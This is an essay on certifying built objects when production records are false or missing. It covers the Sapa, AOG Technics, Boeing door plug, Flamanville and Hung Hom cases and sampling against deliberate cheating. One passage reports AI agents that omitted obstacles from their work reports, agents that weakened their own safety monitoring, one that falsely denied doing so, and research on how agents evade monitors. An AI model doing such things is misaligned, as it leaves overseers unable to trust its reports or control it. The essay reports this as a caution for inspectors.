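NASA-STD-6030 is stricter about machines that adjust themselves. It requires the settings to stay fixed throughout a build, which excludes printers that change them in response to sensor readings and software that varies them in advance according to a prediction. To use a self-adjusting machine, a company needs special approval, and NASA notes that someone would have to qualify "the adaptive algorithm" as well as the machine. Material quality would also have to be established separately for each part design, because tests on one shape would no longer show what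 the machine does on another.

### Falsified tests at Sapa Profiles

Anyone who accepts a part based on its records is trusting whoever wrote the records. This is reasonable if the writer knew what happened, reported it truthfully and left out nothing important.

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company, made aluminium sections by pushing metal through shaped dies. Its laboratory pulled apart samples from each lot, and the company certified the results to customers. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), its parent company admitted that employees had falsified thousands of these results between 1996 and 2015.

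At one plant, a manager and others altered about 2,019 results by hand, for example by turning a 2 into a 7. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes used the wrong colour of ink, but customers couldn't notice because they received a freshly typed certificate. When an employee complained, the quality manager replied that new software would soon make such alterations impossible.

The software didn't stop the fraud. The laboratory supervisor, Dennis Balius, and the technicians altered at least 4,126 more results, mostly inside the new system. Balius had written instructions for correcting typing errors, and new technicians learned from them how to alter failing results. Laboratory staff also ran the test machines too fast and slowed them down before audits. In 2014 a technician reported all this to the plant manager by email, but it continued for another year. Balius and the plant manager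 both received bonuses that depended partly on production.

Some of the metal went into frangible joints, seams that an explosive charge breaks open to release a rocket's nose cone. NASA lost two science satellites, in 2009 and 2011, when the nose cones didn't separate. The board that investigated the second loss had no wreckage to examine, according to NASA's summary of its findings. In 2019 NASA concluded that faulty Sapa metal had caused both failures, at a cost of more than $700 million. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud. It disputes NASA's conclusion, and no court has decided the question, according to the Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*.

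Metal from a 2007 order failed when NASA later tested it, although Sapa's certificate showed passing results. By then nobody could recover the original computer data to check whether someone had altered it.

A little random retesting would probably have exposed the fraud much sooner. If each of the 4,126 computer alterations represented a separate lot and customers had retested one lot in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one falsified lot would have been about 98 percent, or 87 percent if half of the falsified lots had passed the retest. Such sparse testing would have given almost no protection to the buyer of any particular lot. Customers would also have had to follow up a failed retest, since a single failure might look like bad luck.

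### Forged certificates at AOG Technics

The false records in the Sapa case came from the company named on them. AOG Technics, a British parts trader, also falsified where its records came from. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, used a home computer to alter genuine release certificates, the documents that certify a part's airworthiness. He also invented employees to sign the paperwork.

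Between 2019 and 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Airlines grounded aircraft, and airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025 and was sentenced to four years and eight months on 23 February 2026. The Serious Fraud Office's case to recover the proceeds was still open after the sentencing.

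Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reported that thousands of the parts were second-hand. Some may have been good, but a used engine part can look sound when most of its safe life is gone, and an airline can't tell how much is left without a true history. Better inspection wouldn't fully solve this, because the missing information is about past use.

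The fraud ended when an airline asked the engine maker Safran, the supposed source of one part, whether the part's certificate was real. The check took little effort and didn't require testing the part.

### The door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as the aircraft climbed through 14,830 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel about the size of a door that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

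The trouble began with five badly fitted rivets near the plug. A contract mechanic for the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, stamped them as replaced. A Boeing inspector caught the false record by looking at the rivets and finding them "just painted over". The record was apparently a mistake, as Spirit said the mechanic had confused this aircraft with another.

Someone at Boeing opened the door plug on or before the morning of 18 September 2023 so that Spirit could replace damaged rivets, which meant taking out the plug's bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the reinstallation steps and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody made one. On the evening of 19 September, someone closed the plug without the bolts. At about 18:39, employees happened to text each other a photograph showing three of the four bolt positions empty, but nobody acted on it.

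On 20 September an inspector signed off the area as ready for insulation. The inspector later told investigators that this meant checking for a signature on every step of the rivet job, not looking at the aircraft. Every step was signed, and nothing in the file indicated that anyone had opened the plug, so nothing prompted the inspector to check it.

The NTSB found other weaknesses. The instructions on removals were more than 50 pages long, and the only door specialist with experience opening plugs was on leave. None of the people interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. Since 2018, Boeing had documented 62 openings or removals of these plugs on 28 aircraft, all with the required paperwork. Those files wouldn't include an opening that nobody recorded, so an auditor who read them could have wrongly concluded that employees always followed the procedure.

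Anyone looking at the plug before the wall panels went on could have seen that the bolts were missing. Boeing and Spirit have since worked on a design that makes the mistake easier to notice. Removed bolts would hang from cords, and new retaining devices would block installation of the wall panel until someone engaged them. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

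### What a signed log can prove

Companies often propose tamper-evident logs to address untrustworthy records. These logs use a *hash*, a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log's owner could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, so the machine should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the customer. A digital signature also ties each entry to a secret key held by one person or machine.

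Together these show which key signed an entry and that the entry hasn't changed since, but not that it was true when written or that the log is complete. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, but not events that were never recorded.

| Failure | Would signatures have exposed it? | What else could have |
|---|---|---|
| AOG's forged certificates | Yes, if buyers had checked them against the real maker's key | Asking the supposed maker |
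| Sapa's altered results | Only if the test machine had signed each reading and customers had received it | Retesting the metal |
| Sapa's badly run tests | No | Watching an ordinary day's tests, or retesting |
| Spirit's mistaken rivet stamp | No | Looking at the rivets, as Boeing did |
| Boeing's missing removal record | No | Looking at the plug before covering it |

A signature is most useful when the machine adds it as it takes the measurement, before anyone can edit the number. After the fraud, Sapa's owners automated their tensile testing, which removes some chances to interfere. But the quality manager had earlier expected software to end the alterations, and people with access to it kept making them.

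### When the machine writes its own record

An ordinary machine controller has no incentive, such as a production bonus, to change a 2 to a 7 in its log. Its sensors can still make the log wrong or incomplete, but investigators can usually find such faults by testing the machine.

AI agents' written accounts of their own work are harder to rely on. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than the previous one in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (2026) described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.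 One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

These agents were working on computers, not building anything, so the lesson for construction is an analogy. The omissions are the more worrying part for an inspector. If an AI agent runs a robot that fits bolts and the torque wrench fails halfway through the night, a morning summary that leaves this out would look exactly like one from a good night, just as the door plug file looked complete. The agent could still add a valid signature to that summary.

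A transcript, which other software records automatically as the agent works, is usually better evidence than the agent's own summary because the agent doesn't choose what goes into it. But this is true only if the agent can't bypass the recorder. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from the AI evaluation group METR (2026), describes how two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring.

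An inspector can judge a self-report like any other inspection method, by how often it reveals a fault that occurred. Suppose 5 percent of overnight builds include a harmful stall. If the machine reports 90 percent of stalls, a build with a clean report has about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. If it reports only half, the chance is 2.6 percent. If it never reports them, the chance is still 5 percent, the same as without a report.

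Engineers can measure the reporting rate by causing faults on purpose. They could stall a printer, unplug a sensor or hide a tool on 29 occasions and check whether the machine's report mentions each fault. If all 29 reports do, that would support a reporting rate of at least 90 percent for faults like those, as it would for an ultrasonic inspector's detection rate. This assumes that the machine reports faults at least as reliably in normal operation as in a trial.

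### Independent measurements

Instruments that the machine doesn't control are safer. A separate temperature sensor on a weld, with its own clock and storage, can be used to check the robot's log of preheating the steel. The machine shouldn't be able to switch the sensor off or edit its data, and someone else should calibrate it.

Simple totals can reveal problems that a detailed log leaves out. Suppose a robot reports 500 welds that should each use 20 grams of wire, or 10 kilograms in all. If a separate scale shows that the spool lost only 9.2 kilograms, about 40 welds' worth of metal is missing from the work. The inspector can't tell from the weight which welds are too small or whether the robot skipped some, but knows to measure them. A count of leftover bolts might have raised a similar question about the door plug.

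Independent data also has to last long enough to be useful. NASA advises keeping production records for printed parts for the life of the programme. Security cameras in Boeing's factory might have shown who closed the door plug, but the company kept the video for only 30 days, and the plug blew out 108 days after someone closed it.

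## Certifying an object after the fact

Sometimes an object's production records turn out to be missing or wrong after it is built, and officials have to decide whether people can use it anyway. A few laws set out a procedure for this. For a French nuclear reactor and a Hong Kong railway station, engineers had to work out much of the method as they went along.

### Boats, buildings and home-built aircraft

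The EU has a procedure called *post-construction assessment* for boats whose builder never took responsibility for their conformity, such as a yacht privately imported from outside the EU. Under *Equivalent Conformity Based on Post-Construction Assessment (Module PCA)*, an annex to the 2013 directive on recreational craft, the person who sells the boat or puts it into service takes sole responsibility for declaring that it conforms. That person gives a notified body the technical file and any available information about how the boat has been used. The notified body, which may never learn how the builder made the hull, examines that particular boat and does the tests and calculations it needs.

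The boat's markings show this. A boat's identification number normally shows who built it, where and when. After a post-construction assessment, the notified body's country and code replace the builder's, and the date is the month and year of the assessment. The builder's plate must also include the words "post-construction assessment". A similar mark would be useful on a wall that an inspector accepted without process evidence, because anyone who later wanted to cut a window into it would know to check the inside first.

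Buildings have more hidden parts than boats, so inspectors may need to open them. Under the Indiana Administrative Code's *In-plant inspection; required*, as it stood in March 2024, factory-built structures that lack the state's certification have to be partly dismantled at the factory. State inspectors then look at the construction of the outside walls, load-bearing inside walls, roof and floor, as well as the plumbing and the wall around the electrical panel. The rule doesn't require opening every wall, so inspectors still have to assume that the closed ones are similar. The method also wouldn't work on printed concrete, which can't be taken off and put back like boards.

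In England, an owner who did building work without telling the council can apply for a *regularisation certificate*, provided the work began on or after 11 November 1985. The council can ask the owner to open up the work, test it or take samples. It decides what the owner must fix, based on the rules that applied when the work was done. The certificate is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work complied.

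American rules for home-built aircraft rely more on restricting use. Amateur builders keep a log with photographs, mainly to prove that amateurs did most of the work, but the log can also show an inspector the inside of a wing that is now closed. The FAA or its representative inspects the finished aircraft but doesn't certify that it meets the standards for factory-built ones. The owner then has to test-fly it in an assigned area, traditionally for 25 or 40 hours depending on the engine and propeller, and normally without passengers. Even after that, the owner can't carry people for money.

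Home-built aircraft crash more often than the rest of the general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners. A 2012 NTSB study found that they made up nearly 10 percent of the American fleet but had about 15 percent of its accidents and 21 percent of its fatal accidents in 2011. Per aircraft, that is roughly 1.6 times the accident rate of the rest of the fleet and 2.4 times the fatal accident rate. The gap per flight hour was probably wider, since home-built aircraft tend to fly less.

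We can't attribute all of the extra risk to the missing factory controls, because pilots are often new to these designs, some of which handle unusually. Regulators tolerate the risk partly because it falls mostly on people who chose to build, buy or fly in such an aircraft, an argument that wouldn't work for a block of flats.

### A reactor vessel with too much carbon

Flamanville 3 is a nuclear reactor on the coast of Normandy, owned by the French power company EDF. Its steel pressure vessel holds the fuel and the water that cools it. If the vessel broke, the fuel would lose its cooling. The plant's safety case has no fallback for that, so it has to show that the vessel can't break.

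The vessel has a dome at the bottom and another, the *closure head*, at the top. A forge belonging to the reactor builder Areva made both in 2006 and 2007. *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017), by ASN, then France's nuclear regulator, explains that large steel ingots naturally contain a zone with too much carbon, and that the forge didn't cut enough of it away. The rest ended up in the centre of each dome, where the extra carbon makes the steel less tough, so a crack can spread more easily.

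The fault took years to discover, according to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR*. Rules from 2005 required manufacturers to test ordinary zones of such parts as well as the most heavily stressed ones. ASN reminded Areva of this in July 2007 and again in March 2011, after two files contained only very partial tests. Areva proposed a test programme in 2012 and sent its first results at the end of 2014, when the vessel was already in the reactor building. ASN told the public in April 2015. The process qualification, which should have preceded production, came about seven years after it.

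Laponche and Labrousse (2026), longstanding critics of the project, give a harsher account in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*. They write that Areva had identified the anomaly by 2006 and that the forge had falsified quality documents. Their chronology isn't fully reliable, since they date the public announcement a year too early.

ASN concluded that the domes had failed the legal requirement for qualification. French law still lets the regulator authorise nuclear equipment that fails some requirements, if the applicant has a particular difficulty and shows that the risks are under control. Areva had to compare this option with the alternatives. *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR* (2017), by ASN and its technical advisers at IRSN, reports Areva's estimate that replacing the closure head would take at least 75 months. Areva estimated that repairing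 the bottom would take 86 months, because workers would have to lift out the whole vessel and rebuild part of the structure around it.

#### Showing that a crack wouldn't spread

Areva and EDF needed to know how tough the steel was, how large a crack it might contain, and how severely the reactor would stress it.

Measuring toughness would have destroyed the domes, so laboratories cut up full-size replicas that Areva had made under the same conditions. Laboratories outside the Areva group did most of the testing, and ASN had other organisations monitor it. The steel was less tough than the designers had planned. Areva also had to prove that the replicas were representative by comparing their carbon content with that of the real domes and checking the effect of *quenching*, the rapid cooling that hardens steel.

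Inspectors found no cracks in the real domes large enough for their methods to detect. Areva then assumed, much as spacecraft engineers do, that each dome contained the smallest flaw the inspection could have found. It also listed the events that could stress the domes, mainly sudden changes in water temperature during both ordinary start-ups and accidents such as a break in the cooling system.

Areva combined these into a *reserve factor*:

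reserve factor = toughness / (safety factor × stress)

"Stress" here means the stress at the tip of the assumed crack, which depends on the crack's size as well as the load. A result above 1 means the crack won't start to spread, even with the safety factor included.

Suppose the toughness is 120, the stress is 40 and the safety factor is 2, which gives a reserve factor of 1.5. If extra carbon cuts the toughness by a quarter, the reserve factor drops to about 1.1, which still passes. But stress at a crack's tip grows roughly with the square root of the crack's size. If the smallest crack the inspectors could detect were twice as large, the assumed stress would be about 57 and, with the reduced toughness, the reserve factor would fall to 0.8. The same dome would then fail the check because of the worse inspection, even if it contained no cracks.

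At Flamanville the real factors all stayed above 1, though the carbon had reduced them significantly. ASN accepted that the vessel was strong enough, but wanted EDF to inspect the domes regularly because the margin had shrunk. This was possible for the bottom dome, but ASN wasn't sure it was possible for the closure head, so it limited how long EDF could use that head.

In 2017, ASN concluded that EDF shouldn't use the existing head after the end of 2024. It based this limit on the roughly seven years needed to make a new head, not on a calculation of how fast a crack might grow. When ASN formally authorised the vessel in October 2018, it kept the limit and required tests of how the carbon-rich steel ages at high temperature.

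#### The deadline moves

In 2018 EDF expected to start the reactor in autumn 2019, which would have allowed about five years of use before the closure head had to be replaced. Construction ran late, and by the time of a notice from ASN (2023), EDF planned to commission the reactor in early 2024, only months before the replacement deadline. ASN dropped the fixed date in a resolution of 5 May 2023 and allowed EDF to use the head until the first refuelling outage.

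The reactor started its first chain reaction in September 2024. NEI Magazine reported that the new head was due for delivery that October, but EDF didn't announce its arrival until June 2026, according to Laponche and Labrousse. ASNR, ASN's successor, had authorised the replacement in April 2026 in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026).

EDF scheduled the outage to begin on 26 September 2026 and last about 350 days (*La centrale nucléaire de Flamanville*, 2026), which would put the reactor back in service around September 2027. Three days before the start date, Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) confirmed that the work would include the new head.

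Laponche and Labrousse argue that EDF should have waited for the new head before starting up, which they say would have delayed startup by only a few months. That was a reasonable estimate in May 2024, but given when the head arrived, the wait would have been about two years. The extension also looks less alarming when measured by operating time, because the old head was in service for about two years instead of five, and a reactor that isn't running puts little stress on its vessel. Still, ASN had set a firm date for safety reasons and then moved it when the project was late. Anyone who accepts an object on condition that its owner replaces it later should expect similar pressure to extend the deadline.

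### Opening up Hung Hom station

Engineers at Flamanville knew which two parts were faulty and roughly why, while those at Hung Hom station in Hong Kong had thousands of hidden joints and didn't know which were bad.

The station extension is a concrete box in the ground, with an upper and a lower slab between thick side walls. Many of the steel bars inside are joined by *couplers*, which are threaded metal sleeves. A worker screws a bar into each end. If a bar doesn't go in far enough, the joint may be weak, and nobody can see the joint once the concrete is poured.

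In May 2018, about 18 months after the box was finished, the media reported that workers had cut the threads off some bars so that they only appeared to be connected. The government appointed a commission of inquiry. Its two members, Hartmann and Hansford (2020), in *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works*, found poor workmanship, lax supervision and bad record-keeping. (This is Michael Hartmann, not the American bridge official.)

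Some evidence had disappeared by then. Jason Poon, whose company poured the concrete, had warned the main contractor, Leighton, in January 2017 and mentioned an archive of photographs. Leighton investigated for a week without contacting Poon. Poon later settled a payment dispute with Leighton and destroyed the photographs. He said Leighton had asked him to destroy them, which Leighton denied.

#### The missing forms

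The contractor was supposed to request two hold-point inspections before workers poured concrete, first of the steel and then of the prepared site, with a signed form for each. For the tunnels leading to the station and the sidings where trains park, fewer than half of the forms turned up.

| Area | Inspection | Forms required | Forms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | Steel | 64 | 21 (33%) |
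| North approach tunnels | Before pouring | 59 | 13 (22%) |
| South approach tunnels | Steel | 42 | 23 (55%) |
| South approach tunnels | Before pouring | 44 | 27 (61%) |
| Train sidings | Steel | 659 | 287 (44%) |
| Train sidings | Before pouring | 611 | 344 (56%) |

In January 2019, Hong Kong Free Press reported that about 40 percent of the forms for the north tunnel were missing, but the final count was 72 percent.

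Leighton blamed pressure of work and a cumbersome paper system. Auditors used photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages to help fill the gaps in the records, and confirmed nearly all the essential inspections in the two sets of tunnels, though not in the sidings. The commission called such evidence "second best".

Even a complete set of forms might have been weak evidence that the work was sound. At several joints in the north tunnels, Leighton had ordered bars with straight threads for couplers with tapered threads, and the two don't fit together. The inspectors should have noticed the mismatch before the pour, but leaks and cracks revealed it later.

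The drawings of the finished station weren't reliable either. Engineers working for MTRCL, the railway company that managed the project, opened up 24 places where the upper slab met the walls. At eight of them, the steel didn't match the drawings.

#### Three defect rates from one sample

To find out how many couplers were bad, the *Holistic Report*, MTRCL's investigation of the station box, chose 28 places at random in each slab and exposed at least 84 connections per slab. It used phased-array ultrasound to measure how far each bar went into its coupler, which gave 90 valid results from the upper slab and 93 from the lower, 183 in all.

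A connection passed if no more than two threads were showing and at least 40 millimetres of bar was inside the coupler. Police had measured some bars directly, and their measurements differed seriously from the ultrasound readings, so the team allowed for an error of 3 millimetres and accepted any reading of 37 millimetres or more.

| What counts as bad | Samples | Share of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Threads cut or trimmed | 5 | 2.7% |
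| Bar not connected to the coupler | 8 | 4.4% |
| Any failure to meet the standard | 48 | 26.2% |

Three of the cut bars were also unconnected, so they count in both of the first two rows. Most of the 48 were bars that workers had screwed in, but not far enough. The public scandal was about cutting, which was a small part of the problem.

Because the sample might have understated the defect rate, the team used the highest rate plausible at 95 percent confidence, calculated with the same kind of statistics as for a clean sample. The upper slab had 25 bad samples out of 90 and the lower had 23 out of 93, which gave rates of 36.6 percent and 33.2 percent. For the structural calculations, the team reduced the strength of the connections by these percentages, as if every bad coupler carried no load.

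The team used a reduction of 68.3 percent for connections with a coupler that could fail on either side. This figure also allowed for a small sample. The team applied the same reduction to Area A, a part of the station where nobody had opened anything.

Treating a bar that is 36 millimetres into its coupler as worthless is very cautious. But the statistics may have been too optimistic, because they treat the samples as independent. The team took about three samples from each place, and the *Holistic Report* noted the high share of bad connections at the same location. In the extreme case where all the couplers in one place are good or bad together, 90 samples provide only as much information as 28. If eight of those 28 places were bad, the upper limit would be about 46 percent instead of 36.6.

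Clusters also matter structurally. In December 2015 an inspector found five adjacent bars that were badly installed, all with cut threads. An average reduction of 36.6 percent is little help in assessing a spot where five neighbouring bars all fail, though a thick slab can pass some of the load to other bars.

#### The advisers' higher figures

According to Yau and Tsang of the South China Morning Post, the final report by the government's own expert advisers estimated that the station had about 700 shortened bars, or 3.3 percent of the total, and 1,900 unconnected couplers, or 8.9 percent. The commission had put cutting lower, at no more than 2 to 3 percent.

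The two sets of figures probably come from the same sample. The upper slab gave 90 valid results, and three out of 90 is 3.3 percent, while eight out of 90 is 8.9 percent. If all eight unconnected bars were in that slab, the advisers' 8.9 percent and the table's 4.4 percent describe the same eight bars, divided first by 90 and then by 183. This is an inference from the arithmetic.

The difference between cutting rates of 2.7 and 3.3 percent isn't meaningful, because with three cut bars in 90, the true rate for the upper slab could easily be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. The disagreement was about emphasis. The commission stressed that cutting was rare and didn't threaten the structure, while the advisers stressed that anyone on site should have noticed so many unconnected couplers.

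### Safe, or built to code?

Four structural engineers gave evidence on whether the station was safe as built. Don McQuillan for the commission, Mike Glover for MTRCL and Nick Southward for Leighton said it was, while James Lau for the government said it wasn't. They had largely the same facts but were answering different questions.

McQuillan, Glover and Southward assessed whether this structure, with its actual materials and loads, could do its job safely, which the commission called a *forensic* approach. They pointed to at least 40 percent spare capacity at the top of the upper slab, where it joins the walls. At the bottom of that joint, the slab always presses against the wall, so the couplers there had no structural role, and McQuillan said it would not matter if they were all defective. In two areas, Leighton had improved the joint by replacing over 80 percent of the couplers at the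 top of one wall with continuous bars, though it did so without government approval.

Construction had also been, in effect, an accidental proof test. The box carried its heaviest load then, before the lower slab was there to help hold the walls apart, and showed no sign of distress. Trains and passengers would add less than 10 percent to the present load. The experts saw no point in a deliberate load test, because such a thick structure would hardly bend.

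Lau took a *compliance* approach, checking whether the structure met the building code. The government's lawyers argued that "safe" has a clear meaning only when measured against an objective standard. Lau saw the code as representing what the community expected and what engineers had agreed on over many years. Lau also assumed that steel links between the top and bottom of the slabs were missing wherever the investigators hadn't found them.

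Lau worried that a partly screwed-in bar, even if it was strong enough, might stretch permanently under load and let small cracks open. The other three replied that the stretching in laboratory tests was just the threads settling into place. They also found a problem with the standard itself, because a bar with two threads showing satisfied the coupler maker's installation rule but would fail the stretch test that Lau wanted to apply.

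The forensic side had the better case on whether the station would stand up. Glover and Southward were working for companies that badly wanted it to be safe, but McQuillan, who wasn't, agreed with them. Lau's position has merit for a different reason, which is that the code loses much of its force if a contractor can ignore it and then hire experts to show that the result is safe anyway. The spare strength was also meant to cover problems nobody had thought of, and using it to excuse known defects leaves less for those.

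#### Why strengthening settled the argument

The government and MTRCL agreed on extra building work, which they called "suitable measures". Workers would drill in new bars and thicken the slab along about 65 metres of Area A, add bars along 60 metres of the east wall, and make up for missing links in a small part of the floor area.

Which places need strengthening depends fairly directly on how the assumed loss of strength compares with the spare capacity. If 40 percent of a joint's strength is spare, it can lose 36.6 percent and still carry its load, but not 68.3 percent. For the train sidings, engineers assumed a 35 percent loss and strengthened the roughly 150 metres of wall where the spare capacity was smaller than that.

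All four experts agreed that the station would be safe once this work was done. The commission relied on that consensus and didn't have to decide whether the work was necessary. In the Hong Kong Government's *Government releases and responds to Final Report of Commission of Inquiry*, officials welcomed the conclusion and expected the work to finish by mid-2020.

Strengthening can end this kind of dispute when it costs little compared with further argument and is unlikely to do harm. McQuillan warned that drilling could cut through good bars, so MTRCL planned to drill pilot holes first. Strengthening wasn't possible at Flamanville because nobody could add toughness to a finished dome. The French regulator instead accepted a forensic argument for a vessel that it openly said didn't comply.

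Unwatched construction could run into the same dispute even if the work is excellent. If a robot prints a whole wall in one night and no inspector comes, the wall fails the draft printing standard's rule on first-day inspection. The owner would need a legal exception like the French one, or an official willing to accept other evidence.

### The common method

Neither Areva nor MTRCL wrote down a general procedure for certifying objects after the fact, but one can be put together from what they did.

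| Step | What it needs | Where it ran into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Test twins until they break | Proof that the twins match the object | Areva had to revise its replica tests after the first results |
| Sample the real object | Access to hidden parts, chosen at random | Nobody opened up Area A |
| Assume the worst flaw that inspection could miss | A known detection limit | Police measurements at Hung Hom disagreed with the ultrasound |
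| Check that enough margin remains, or add some | Spare strength, or a way to strengthen the object | Nobody could easily repair the vessel's bottom dome |
| Limit use | Someone prepared to enforce the limit | ASN moved the closure head's deadline |
| Monitor | Access, and warning signs that appear in time | ASN couldn't be sure that EDF could inspect the closure head |

Monitoring can also be too sensitive. The commission first recommended fibre-optic sensors to detect movement at Hung Hom. Because these might set off false alarms, it later recommended regular visual inspections of the most heavily stressed areas instead, for perhaps five years.

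Spare margin is the most important requirement. Engineers must replace any missing evidence with pessimistic assumptions, and the object has to be strong enough to pass under all of them together. Hung Hom mostly passed because its designer had put in much more steel than the loads required. With only the necessary bars, the same couplers would have failed the same calculation. Efficient designs are harder to certify after the fact, which is a reason to leave some extra strength in anything a machine will build unobserved.

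Replicas are useful for studying faults that the process produces every time. Areva's replicas contained too much carbon because the forge made them the same way as the real domes. A replica of Hung Hom would have been useless for counting bad couplers, because each one depended on what a particular worker did that day. Laboratories could still test the effect of the fault by screwing bars partway into couplers and pulling on them. From these tests, McQuillan, Glover and Southward concluded that seven engaged threads were strong enough, though a full connection has about ten.

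The same distinction applies to a wall printed overnight. A twin printed by the same machine from the same batch would probably reveal a bad mix, but it would not reveal a single stall unless someone knew about the stall and repeated it. That knowledge would have to come from a log, so proving that a twin is representative usually requires some process evidence, or enough measurements of the real object to make up for the missing evidence.

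An inspector without a log could have test walls printed with stalls of different lengths, drill into some joints in the real wall, assume that the worst stall happened at the worst height, and check whether the wall could still carry the roof. If it could, the owner might be allowed to use the building with a load limit and a yearly check for cracks. This would cost far more than keeping a log. EDF and MTRCL went to similar trouble because starting again would have taken years, but a printed wall can be replaced in a night or two, so it would often make more sense to knock it down and print another with somebody watching.

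## When the maker or the product is built to pass the test

At Hung Hom, some workers cut the threads off bars so that the bars only looked connected, and Sapa's laboratory staff typed passing results over failing ones. The detection rates and sampling formulas used so far mostly treat faults as accidents. They can be badly wrong when somebody knows how the inspector works and has a reason to get past the inspection.

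### Four sources of defects

Some defects happen by chance, as when a gas supply fails or a printer stalls, and nobody intends or hides them. Inspection methods work best against these defects.

In concealed negligence, somebody skips a step and covers it up. The fault is still ordinary, so a test that can detect that kind of fault will find it. But the inspector can no longer trust the records, and the maker may point the inspector towards the good parts.

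A maker can optimise for the test without being dishonest. Suppose an inspector always drills into a printed wall at chest height because it is easy to reach, and the printing company keeps whichever machine settings get the best test results. Over many walls, the company will end up with settings that make good joints at chest height. The joints near the floor could get worse without anyone knowing, including the company.

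A saboteur builds in a fault that inspection is likely to miss. Published detection rates don't apply to such faults, because researchers measured those rates on flaws that nobody had chosen for being hard to find. On Purdue's mock bridge, all 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks. If a saboteur used only cracks like those, the detection rate would be close to zero.

| Source of the defect | Assumption that fails | What still helps |
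|---|---|---|
| Chance | None, if the test can detect the fault | Ordinary sampling and testing |
| Concealed negligence | The records are honest | Testing parts that the maker didn't choose |
| Optimisation | A good test result means good performance elsewhere | Changing the test, or measuring in ordinary use |
| Sabotage | Hidden faults are as easy to find as accidental ones | Comparison with a trusted reference, or repairs that work wherever the fault is |

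### Drawing the sample after the work is finished

Random sampling works well against a dishonest maker. If 10 of a robot's 200 welds are bad, an inspector who tests 52 at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one bad weld. The chance is the same wherever the maker put the bad welds, because the maker had to choose the places before the inspector drew the sample.

Random sampling only works if the inspector draws the sample after the work is finished. If the inspector names the 52 welds the day before, the maker can do those properly and neglect the rest. If the inspector always tests the welds nearest the ladder, the maker can eventually learn which ones matter. Sapa's staff could slow their test machines down before audits because they knew when the auditors were coming. The maker also mustn't have time to repair anything between the draw and the test. For a wall printed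 overnight, the inspector could roll dice in the morning to choose where to test.

Inspectors also have to decide how often to visit. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring cheating and, if it happens anyway, detecting it quickly.

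In the simplest version, a contractor saves £1,000 by leaving out some steel but loses £9,000 if an inspector catches it. If the inspector visits with probability *q* and always catches the omission, leaving out the steel earns the contractor 1,000(1 − *q*) − 9,000*q* on average, which is positive only if *q* is below 10 percent. In general, cheating loses money on average if the probability of a visit is above gain / (gain + loss). If a visit catches only 80 percent of cheating, the threshold in this example rises to 12.5 percent.

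The inspector should also publish the inspection rate in advance, while keeping the dates secret. An inspector who decides afresh each day will be tempted to skip visits once contractors behave well, and then contractors will start cheating again. If a visit costs £100 and missing steel costs the public £2,000, the equilibrium is for the inspector to visit 10 percent of the time and the contractor to cheat 5 percent of the time. Heavier fines don't reduce that 5 percent, because the inspector responds by visiting less. But if the inspector publicly commits to visiting a random 11 percent of sites, cheating loses money on average, so a contractor who cares only about money won't do it.

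When a robot does the work, the company that runs it pays the fine. If the company doesn't know the robot is skimping, the threat of a fine does little to prevent that, so the inspector has to rely on detection.

### How the nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, so it has to assume that somebody might be hiding something. It wants a high chance of finding at least one defective item if enough are defective to add up to a "significant quantity" of material, as Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain. The usual formula is:

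*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*m*))

*N* is the number of items, *m* is the number that would have to be defective, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 15 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. A significant quantity of uranium-235 in this form is 75 kilograms, so someone would have to empty five containers to get that much. With β at 5 percent, *n* is 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)), or about 90.1, so the inspectors check 91 containers. The formula is slightly cautious. Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation gives the same number or up to three fewer, and here it gives 90.

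A more careful thief could take a tenth of the material from each of 50 containers. A check for empty containers would miss this, but *m* is now 50, so the inspectors need to measure only 12 containers precisely. Nuclear inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements of a few.

For buildings, *m* depends on how many bad joints the structure can survive. If a frame with 200 welds is in danger only when at least 10 are bad, 52 tests are enough. If one bad weld can bring it down, the same formula gives 190 tests. A design that tolerates a few bad joints therefore needs far fewer tests to check for cheating, and it is also safer when a fault is accidental.

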